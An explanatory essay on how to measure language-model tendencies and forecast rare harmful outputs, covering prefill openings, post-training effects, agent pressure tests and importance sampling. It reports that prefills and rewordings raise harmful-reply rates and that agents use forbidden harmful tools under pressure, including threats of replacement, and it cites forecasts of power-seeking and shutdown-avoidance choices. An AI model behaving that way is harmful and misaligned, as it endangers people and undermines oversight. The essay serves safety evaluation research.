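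The importance of a response's opening words carries over better. Wang and colleagues gave the base version of Olmo 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones in similar language. When the response began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both kinds, even a safe request about stopping a Python process. When it began with "Okay,", the model gave a harmful response to 42.4% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 0.2% after the reasoning cue, which also contains "Okay" but puts a full stop and two line breaks before it.

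The rate at which "the base model" helps with unsafe requests is therefore an average over openings whose rates differ by a factor of 200. Post-training can change that average by changing which openings are common. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training also made most of its changes near the first few tokens, so the average probably shifts this way in chat models too. Their experiment doesn't measure that shift.

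### Can context still bring out the alternatives?

If post-training only made one character the default, a prompt should still be able to elicit the others. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* In their terms, a model shows default collapse when its responses to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, and in-context steerability is its ability to adopt another when the prompt explicitly asks for it. A model could have a very narrow default and still be fully steerable.

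One study used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six scales, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They counted a dilemma as steerable only if the model followed instructions to take either side.

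Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and fell as training continued, even on topics left out of training. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and steerability fell more when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. When steering failed, the models gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. Steerability declined later in free text, and some models could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing the matching option.

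Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still identify which answer expressed the requested view. In most failures they couldn't, so only a small share of failures came from models recognizing the right answer but not following the instruction. The Llama models ended with scores close to zero on both recognition and steering. A small number of training updates on recognition questions raised both scores above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. The similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts may have contributed to these gains.

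The training was deliberately one-sided, and GPT-4.1 mini was already a chat model before it began, so the size of the loss can't be generalised to ordinary chatbots. But the experiment does show that a post-trained model may neither express a view by default nor produce it on request, even if its base model gave that view a substantial probability. The speed of the recovery suggests that training had not erased the view from the network.

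### Possibility or tendency?

Opening tokens can also change how a model responds after extensive post-training. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen3 model trained to reason at length and started its reasoning with the first few tokens of a direct answer from the Instruct version. On a test of factual questions, its median response shrank from 1,128 to 477 tokens and its accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.7%. Mao and colleagues call the effect "transient and unstable" because it depends on someone supplying the tokens. After reinforcement learning that used such openings, the model began with a direct answer without being given the tokens, and its accuracy reached 28.3%.

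A propensity is a rate across stated situations, so before that training the model tended to answer directly in situations where the opening was already there. In ordinary use, the rate also depends on how often the model writes the opening itself. If it does so once in a million runs and the behaviour follows in 90% of those cases, the behaviour appears by this route about 0.9 times in a million runs. The 90% is a tendency only where a user, an attacker or a piece of software supplies the opening.

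The Olmo experiment shows how much these two rates can differ. After Wang and colleagues removed "okay" from the last stage of pretraining, the probability of "Okay" in the cue fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. But when they supplied the word themselves, the model reasoned as before.

A behaviour that two tokens can elicit is arguably more than a bare possibility, since later training can make those tokens common. That is a good reason to look for such openings, but how much the resulting behaviour shows depends on what the opening already contains. "Okay," doesn't mention harm, so the harmful replies that follow it come from the model's own associations. In a contrasting example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and prefilled its reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued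 with "making paperclips".

The prefilled words had already established that the speaker had a secret goal, so the model only had to name one. Making paperclips is a standard goal for a dangerous AI in writing about AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged that goal. They think the model produced a plausible secret for a stock AI character. To treat the reply as evidence of a tendency, a researcher would have to show that the model starts such sentences without a prefill, or that it acts on the goal when nobody has mentioned a goal.

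## Can a probability show how strong a tendency is?

The strength of a tendency, as opposed to its frequency, is how much it takes to stop the model from acting on it. Two models might both turn down a bribe in 99.9% of runs, but one of them might give in as soon as the bribe doubles.

Post-training makes strength hard to read from probabilities because it pushes many of them close to 0 or 1. Tendencies with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 will most likely both show no exceptions in a hundred runs, but their log-odds are far apart, at 6.9 and 11.5 nats. A researcher who can read the logits might therefore conclude that sharpened probabilities are useless for ranking tendencies and rank them by logit gaps instead.

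### When would the logit gap measure strength?

Suppose an angry user lowers the log-odds of every refusal by *s* nats. A refusal with a gap of *d* nats then has a probability of σ(d − s), so the model refuses in fewer than half of runs once *s* exceeds *d*. In that case, the gap equals the strength of the tendency, measured in nats of pressure. Pressure of 6 nats would lower the refusal probability of 0.999 to 0.71 and leave the other refusal at 0.996.

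This only works if the same pressure moves every log-odds by about the same amount, and training doesn't guarantee that. If the angry user lowers the log-odds of one refusal by 8 nats and another by 1, the refusal with the larger gap may fail first. Jaipersaud and Creager's results give some support for using the logit gap, because the order of their conflicts partly held when they put the conflicts into stories. But large gaps can also be fragile. GPT-4o's 14.75-nat gap between A and B, for example, reversed when Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages in their prompt.

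### Two models that act badly in 30% of trials

Two hypothetical models are tested in the same 100 situations. One has a 0.3 probability of acting badly in every situation. The other always acts badly in 30 of them and never in the other 70. Across all the situations, both have an average probability of acting badly of 30%.

If we run each model ten times in one randomly chosen situation, the even model has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, probability of acting badly at least once. For the patchy model the probability is 30%, because the other nine tries only repeat the result of the first.

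Statisticians describe the difference by splitting the variance of the outcome, counting a bad act as 1 and anything else as 0. If *p_s* is the probability of a bad act in situation *s* and *p* is the average over situations, then

p(1 − p) = average of p_s(1 − p_s) + variance of p_s

The first term on the right is the variation from run to run within a situation, and the other is the variation between situations. The total is 0.21 for both models, but all of it is within situations for the even model and between situations for the patchy one.

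If a tester picks ten situations at random and runs each a hundred times, the estimated rate has a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points for the even model and about 14 for the patchy one. Testing more situations would reduce the error for the patchy model, but repeating the same ten more often would not. Blocking the 30 situations where the patchy model acts badly would make it safe, but the even model would still act badly in 30% of runs in the other situations.

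Sharpening a model's probabilities makes its behaviour depend more on how a request is worded. Suppose a base model acts badly with a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another. If post-training multiplies the log-odds by ten, these become 0.98 and 0.02. The average is still 50%, but the share of the variance that lies between wordings rises from 4% to 93%. If someone tested only one wording, the model would appear to have a firm tendency either to act badly or to avoid doing so, depending on which wording they chose.

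So the more deterministic a model's answers are, the less its probability on one prompt shows about its behaviour under similar prompts. The base model's 0.6 was at least a fair guide to its rate under the other wording.

### Do chat models depend more on wording?

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this split for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (2023) and for its chat version. They took 1,000 factual questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and wrote paraphrases of each question. They drew 12 answers per question, spread over the paraphrases, and converted each answer into an embedding. The table shows how much of the variance among the answers lay between paraphrases. The last column gives their baseline for a model that ignores wording. The baseline isn't zero because the averages of a few random answers differ by chance.

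| | Base | Chat | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 2 paraphrases | 34.0% | 38.0% | 16.7% |
| Natural Questions, 2 paraphrases | 25.5% | 32.1% | 16.7% |
| TriviaQA, 6 paraphrases | 52.8% | 53.5% | 50.0% |
| Natural Questions, 6 paraphrases | 53.4% | 54.6% | 50.0% |

The chat model's share is higher in every row, and Cox and colleagues conclude that this model is more sensitive to wording. They suggest that post-training may make a model overfit to particular strings of words.

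However, the measure is a ratio, so it also rises when a model's answers to a single wording become more alike, even if the paraphrases differ no more than before. The formula also includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which gives a score of 50% to any question the model answers identically all 12 times. If the published figures are averages over questions, a model that repeats itself more often would score higher in the two-paraphrase rows for that reason alone. In the six-paraphrase rows, where 50% is also the baseline, this effect nearly disappears, and the gap between the models shrinks to about one point.

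Cox and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on the ratio. They used the total variance of the 12 answers to predict whether the model was right, and scored the predictions by AUROC. Spreading the answers over six paraphrases, instead of taking all 12 from one, raised the chat model's score from 79.2% to 83.6% on TriviaQA and from 68.1% to 73.1% on Natural Questions. The base model's scores barely changed. So some of the chat model's uncertainty appears only when the wording changes. This is what we would expect if sharpening moves variation from within prompts to between them, though the evidence comes from one pair of small models answering factual questions.

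### Agents under pressure

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tested how much pressure it takes to make agents break a rule against using a harmful tool. Each of their 979 scenarios gives the agent a task in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security or self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources). The agent gets two tools for the task, one safe and one harmful. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault isn't its own.

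The agent then receives up to 12 messages of rising intensity, from increasingly senior people. The six kinds of pressure include deadlines, financial losses, threats to replace the agent, and hints that nobody is watching. After each message the agent has up to 12 turns to write or use tools. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four fields.

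Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6% without pressure messages and 46.9% with all of them. The table shows five models that started with similar scores. Its last column gives the average pressure level at which each model gave in, counting only the runs in which it did.

| | No pressure | Full pressure | Level when it gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.8 |
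| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 4.5 |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash do harm at almost the same rate. Under pressure, Gemini is more than six times as likely as Claude to do harm. Their starting log-odds differ by 0.03 nats, but the pressure messages moved Claude's by 1.3 nats and Gemini's by 4.5. These are rates over many scenarios, so they don't directly test the logit gap within a single decision. However, they show that we can't assume the same pressure shifts different models equally.

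Some of the increase comes from the length of the test. An agent under full pressure has 13 rounds in which it could use the harmful tool, while an agent without pressure has one. Suppose GPT-4o were like the even model, with a 4.7% chance of using the tool in every round, whatever the messages said. After 13 rounds it would have used the tool in 1 − 0.953¹³, or 46.5%, of the scenarios, which is almost exactly its actual score. The match may be a coincidence, because over 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message. But comparing the first two columns can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of repetition.

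The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's actual score is twice its calculated one, so repetition alone can't explain it. Claude's actual score is far lower than its calculated one, which suggests that its harmful calls were concentrated in a few scenarios and that, like the patchy model, it stayed safe in most of the others however often it tried.

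The last column is a poor measure of strength because it leaves out the runs in which a model never gave in. Claude's 1.8 comes only from the one scenario in eight where Claude failed, so the figure doesn't show that Claude is weaker than GPT-4o, which failed later but nearly four times as often.

Sehwag and colleagues also gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, while keeping the warnings about what they do. Under full pressure, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 12.2% to 47.1%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score hardly changed, at 78.6%. The models that had best resisted the pressure messages were among the most sensitive to the renaming. A tendency's strength can depend on which change is tested, so anyone who reports it as a single number has to specify the change.

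### A scale of what it takes to override a bias

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity as a hidden level and build strength into its scale. They start from item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing, which places people's abilities and the difficulty of questions on a common scale. A standard version gives the probability of a right answer as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply that probability rises with ability.

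More ability never hurts in this formula, but an agent can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Each question therefore gets a band of suitable levels, from b_l to b_u, and the formula becomes a product of two curves:

P(right answer) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the model's level of a tendency such as risk aversion, and *A* is a constant that makes the curve peak at 1 in the middle of the band. Replacing *a* with *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, where *r* is half the band's width, keeps the probability near 0.5 at either end of the band.

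In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, and the suitable band runs from −3 to 1. With *a* set to 1, a model at level −1 always chooses correctly. The probability of a correct choice falls to 0.54 at level 1 and to 0.17 at level 2, where the model usually takes the safe $10.

The width of the band depends on how much the model would lose by acting on a bias. Suppose a model likes red and has to choose the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, it takes a strong preference. Two models might both choose red in 99% of runs when the pots hold the same amount, yet get very different levels on the scale because one of them also chooses red when that means losing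 $100. The researchers estimate a model's level by finding the θ that makes its whole pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

The researchers tested 12 models on four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Each propensity had about 250 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 rated the bands. They also used system prompts to push each model towards seven levels from −3 to +3. The measured level usually followed the prompted level closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in most cases, but for extraversion the correlation was only 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for another model.

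This scale doesn't settle how strong a tendency is either. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 had a risk level of −2.79, which means that it would keep gambling even when doing so meant a very large loss. Measured by incentives, that is an extreme bias. Yet the correlation between the risk level requested in the system prompt and the measured level was 0.95, so a few sentences of instruction could shift the bias.

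Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether the ratings help to predict behaviour by training a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right. Its inputs were ratings of how much each question demands of 18 abilities, with or without ratings of the propensities involved. On six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, adding the propensity ratings raised the AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier was tested on a benchmark it hadn't been trained on. The improvement appeared in 10 of the 12 models and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). When the classifier had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. Both gains are small. The propensity ratings also describe the questions, not the models, so the test supports the rated bands more than the estimated level of any model.

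In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the method to 28 propensities, from altruism to the need for power, with 8,376 questions. The rubrics define the strength of a bias by the stakes needed to override it. At level 1 in either direction, moderate stakes are enough. Level 2 requires something like the survival of the agent or its company, and at level 3 nothing overrides the bias. For example, a system that runs a power grid has an extreme bias against cooperation if it lets its own sector be destroyed rather than connect to a neighbour's grid.

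Romero and colleagues release the new battery without estimating any model's level, so it is not yet known whether such levels predict anything. They did check whether GPT-5.1 assigned each question the band its generator intended. It matched both ends of the band on 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. A one-level difference is large on this scale, because it can separate a bias that a lost bonus would override from one that only a catastrophe would override.

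### Does a strong preference make a model try harder?

The stakes in these questions are hypothetical, and the model only has to pick an option. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether preferences measured by such choices affect what a model does on other tasks.

The researchers first gave seven chat models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, long series of choices between two outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another. From these choices they fitted a utility for each outcome. The larger the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the outcome with the higher utility, so a utility gap resembles a logit gap, although it is estimated from choices instead of logits. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%, so the preferences were coherent.

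The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low. Three language models, which were not told about the outcomes, judged which entry was better. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

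| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won, without ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort improved the work in 25 of them. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays didn't change the result. Larger utility gaps didn't lead to more wins either. This is evidence against the idea that a larger gap marks a stronger motive, because the gaps predicted the models' choices very well but didn't predict their effort.

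Zhou and Ackerman infer that strange preferences found by this method are not necessarily a safety concern, since they don't motivate models in the way that desires motivate animals. That seems right about effort, but the preferences could still be harmful. An agent that allocates medical supplies or recommends charities has to choose between outcomes, so its preferences can directly determine what it does. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

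The null result might also reflect training rather than weak preferences. Developers train assistants to do good work for whoever asks, so a model might write equally well for a cause it ranks low. However, the models did worse work for causes that most people would call harmful, so the cause can affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because post-training had probably taught models to avoid them, and did not use the models' own rankings.

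Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences from direct questions with those inferred from strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment when answering the questions than when playing. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task earns a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives it. Persistence reflects motivation more directly than essay quality does, so a preference that has no effect on a model's writing could still affect how long it keeps working.

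## Can probabilities forecast actions too rare to sample?

The studies so far measured behaviours common enough to count. Developers also worry about much rarer actions, because a popular chatbot answers very many requests. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million action happens once a day on average, and at least once on 63% of days.

Ruling out a rare action by sampling takes many runs. If the action has probability *p*, then *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small *p* this is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A tester who sees no case in *n* runs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n. A thousand runs without the action are still compatible with a rate of 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million such runs. Measuring a rare rate takes even more computation.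 *SCARCE* (2026) puts the number of network passes needed to estimate a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10% at about ten million.

Post-training tends not to eliminate such rare actions. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own samples, so it directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model happens to write it. Bad replies therefore get fewer direct corrections as they become rarer. The researchers tested this on a very small model with two-token replies, so that they could calculate the exact total probability of a list of bad words. Standard training reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly any further.

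Token probabilities can provide information about rare actions that counting sampled outputs cannot. Suppose a harmful opening has a probability of one in ten million after one prompt and one in a trillion after another. A thousand runs of each prompt would almost certainly never produce the opening, but one pass through the network per prompt gives both probabilities.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

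Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict a model's behaviour over many more queries than they test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour being studied. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how high these will get as the number of queries grows.

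It starts by computing the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set and converting it to a score, which rises with *p*:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the ten highest scores, the researchers take the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

The slope *a* is negative, since fewer queries reach a higher score. Among *n* queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share of 1/n reaches. Putting S = 1/n into the line gives

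ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a

and the forecast for the riskiest query is p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values such as flood heights. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln *p* for the riskiest query by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 queries and about one in 460 for 100,000.

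To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, because this takes only one pass. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

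| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline does worse because ordinary queries largely determine its curve. It also underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, against 34% for the fit to the top ten, so it is more often falsely reassuring. But the top-ten fit's average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

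The same researchers also forecast choices between actions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and asked it two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad option were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, against 0.12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had raised that probability above 0.5, the errors were 0.19 for their method and 0.28 for the baseline. The errors are all small partly because the probabilities were much larger than the probability of generating a fixed sentence.

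### Finding rare cases or extrapolating to them

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models under greedy decoding, where an output is rare only if few prompts lead to it. They generated eight kinds of random prompts, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and compared two families of methods for estimating how often a random prompt would make a particular token the most likely one.

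Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution *q*, under which the rare output is common, and corrects for the change by weighting each case. If *p(x)* is the original probability of prompt *x*, then

P(output) = average, over prompts drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x) if the output occurs, otherwise 0]

Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under *p* and one half under *q*, and *q* raises the probability of every prompt that produces it by the same factor. Each of those prompts then has a weight of two in a million. In 500 draws from *q*, we expect about 250 such prompts, and 250 × 0.000002 / 500 gives one in a million. Wu and Hilton built *q* by favouring prompts that raise the target token's logit. One version adjusted each position in the prompt separately, and another searched for combinations of tokens that jointly raise the logit.

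The other family of methods records the logits on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to them and calculates how often the target token would have the highest logit, so it never needs to find a case where that happens. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one. If the gap averages 20 nats with a standard deviation of 4, the target has the highest logit only when the gap is five standard deviations below its average, which happens about once in 3.5 million prompts. A more elaborate version splits the internal values behind the logits into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 prompts into 4.3 billion artificial cases.

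The models were small transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion prompts per recipe to find the true rates, then tested the methods on tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing each method only 65,536 runs. Both versions of importance sampling beat the recombination method. The bell curve method did worst, barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

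This ranking depended on adjusting each method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know. Wu and Hilton made the adjustment because many raw estimates were zero, which their scoring rule can't handle. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method overestimated them. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event through a series of thresholds. If each threshold keeps a tenth of the cases, six of them reach one in a million. Under a rule that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than recombination on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When the rule penalised underestimates much more, recombination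 did better because it erred on the high side. A tester who mainly worries about underestimating a risk might reasonably prefer recombination.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that produces the output. A later paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), reports calculations that outperform sampling without drawing any samples. So far this works for wide, untrained networks with random weights.

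### Sampling from a steered copy

A chat model that samples its replies can also, on rare occasions, give a harmful reply to a prompt it usually handles safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured this by brute force. They gave five small chat models 313 harmful requests, sampled 10,000 replies to each at temperature 1, and had another language model judge them. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

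| | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To get such rates more cheaply, they used importance sampling on replies instead of prompts. They drew replies from a steered copy of the model, meaning one whose internal activations they had shifted to make harmful replies more common. Each reply's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This is a product over tokens:

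p(x)/q(x) = Π_t p(x_t | earlier tokens) / q(x_t | earlier tokens)

Small differences compound in this product. If the ratio were 1.05 at every token, the weight after 200 tokens would be about 17,000, and a few such replies could dominate the estimate. The copy therefore has to stay close to the original. Angell and colleagues mixed the copy's token probabilities with the original's, and could also switch to the original partway through a reply, after which every ratio is 1. They chose the settings by testing them on a tenth of the requests.

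With 500 weighted samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and its estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. With the same number of samples, it was also at least as accurate as plain sampling in estimating how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

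The benchmark is less reliable for very rare actions, though. If an action occurs at a rate of one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 plain samples will contain no case of it 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left requests with no observed case out of the main comparison, so that comparison can't confirm their smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹² for a request to Phi-4.

A more basic problem is that the copy may miss some of the ways the original would act. Suppose the original model's risk of one in a million is split evenly between two kinds of harmful reply. The copy writes one kind half the time and the other only once in a million runs. With 500 samples, we would almost certainly see only the common kind and estimate half the true risk. If the other kind appeared once, its weight of 0.5 would raise the estimate to one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. The method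 is right on average over many repetitions, but testers usually run it only once.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing and had rates below one in ten million, their version was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the training of the copy included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't show whether the copy has missed some way the event can happen.

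Another method needs only the model's completions, so outsiders could use it on closed models. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut a text at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest, keeping changes in a way that favours unusual texts. They then correct for this bias in their estimates. On a tiny model trained on children's stories, they used the method to estimate how often a story would be very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could with the same number of tokens. Some of the lowest estimates still changed a lot when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so they are probably right only to an order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known rates, it found no cases of those rarer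 than about one in 100,000.

### Why miscalibration doesn't matter here

None of these methods needs the model's confidence to be calibrated. Importance sampling uses *p(x)* only as the rate at which the model writes a reply, and *p(x)* is still exactly that rate after post-training. The copy we sample from can be even worse calibrated, as long as we know its probabilities. Sharpening makes the methods more useful, because it leaves more actions too rare to count by ordinary sampling.

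Forecasts over new queries also assume that the highest elicitation probabilities lie on a straight line. The link between probability and frequency holds for each tested query, but doesn't guarantee this. The evidence is that the line worked for the models and queries Jones and colleagues tried, up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. When they used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write test queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

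### One sentence or every wording

The probability of a fixed harmful sentence is only a lower limit on the probability of the act, because the model could give the same information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 for the rarer cases, and counted those that contained a key term. The highest rates often followed the expected line here too. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether its rate would exceed 0.5 75% of the time. But this test estimates rates by counting replies, so it can't measure very low ones.

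Importance sampling can cover all wordings if a judge decides which replies count, but then the estimate includes the judge's mistakes. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. With more samples, both plain and importance sampling would converge on about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high.

### From the test to the deployed system

The probability of a rare action is very sensitive to the sampling settings. If a harmful opening has a probability of one in a million at temperature 1 and competes with one other token, lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes it about 370 times rarer. Truncation could remove it altogether. A forecast made at temperature 1 with the full vocabulary therefore doesn't apply to a model that is sampled differently. Importance sampling can account for the settings if its weights use the probabilities left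 after temperature and truncation are applied.

Rare actions are harder to forecast for agents that use tools. The mathematics carries over in principle, because the tools respond in the same way to the original and the copy, so only the model's own tokens, including those in its reasoning, affect the weight. But a steady 1% difference in probability per token compounds to a factor of more than 10²¹ over 5,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason first. The choices that Jones and colleagues forecast were answers to two-option questions, and Jaipersaud and Creager's results show that such answers can differ widely from what an agent does.

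Importance sampling also makes the agent fail often during the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applies the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to agents outside language modelling, warns that this can be dangerous when failures are severe. A steered agent with access to real accounts could do the damage the test was meant to prevent. Testers would therefore need simulated tools, but the model might act differently with real ones.

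Small changes in the wording of queries can matter just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in seven million to about one in 700. Plain sampling confirmed that rewording has a large effect. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 samples with the original wording and 100 with the riskiest rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61%.

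An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to deployment, but estimates for many prompts can be combined. If *F* is the share of queries with a risk at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a risk above it is 1 − Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues measured *F* on 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the risk in the other 70% well. This was an easy test, because a random split usually puts rewordings of the same request in both parts, and the second part was only a little more than twice the size of the first.

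Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it. Even without such changes, a test set can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one deployment query in 10,000 is of a kind that gets a harmful reply 1% of the time. These queries alone produce one harmful reply per million queries, but a random test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores would then all come from other kinds of query, and the line would be fitted only to those.
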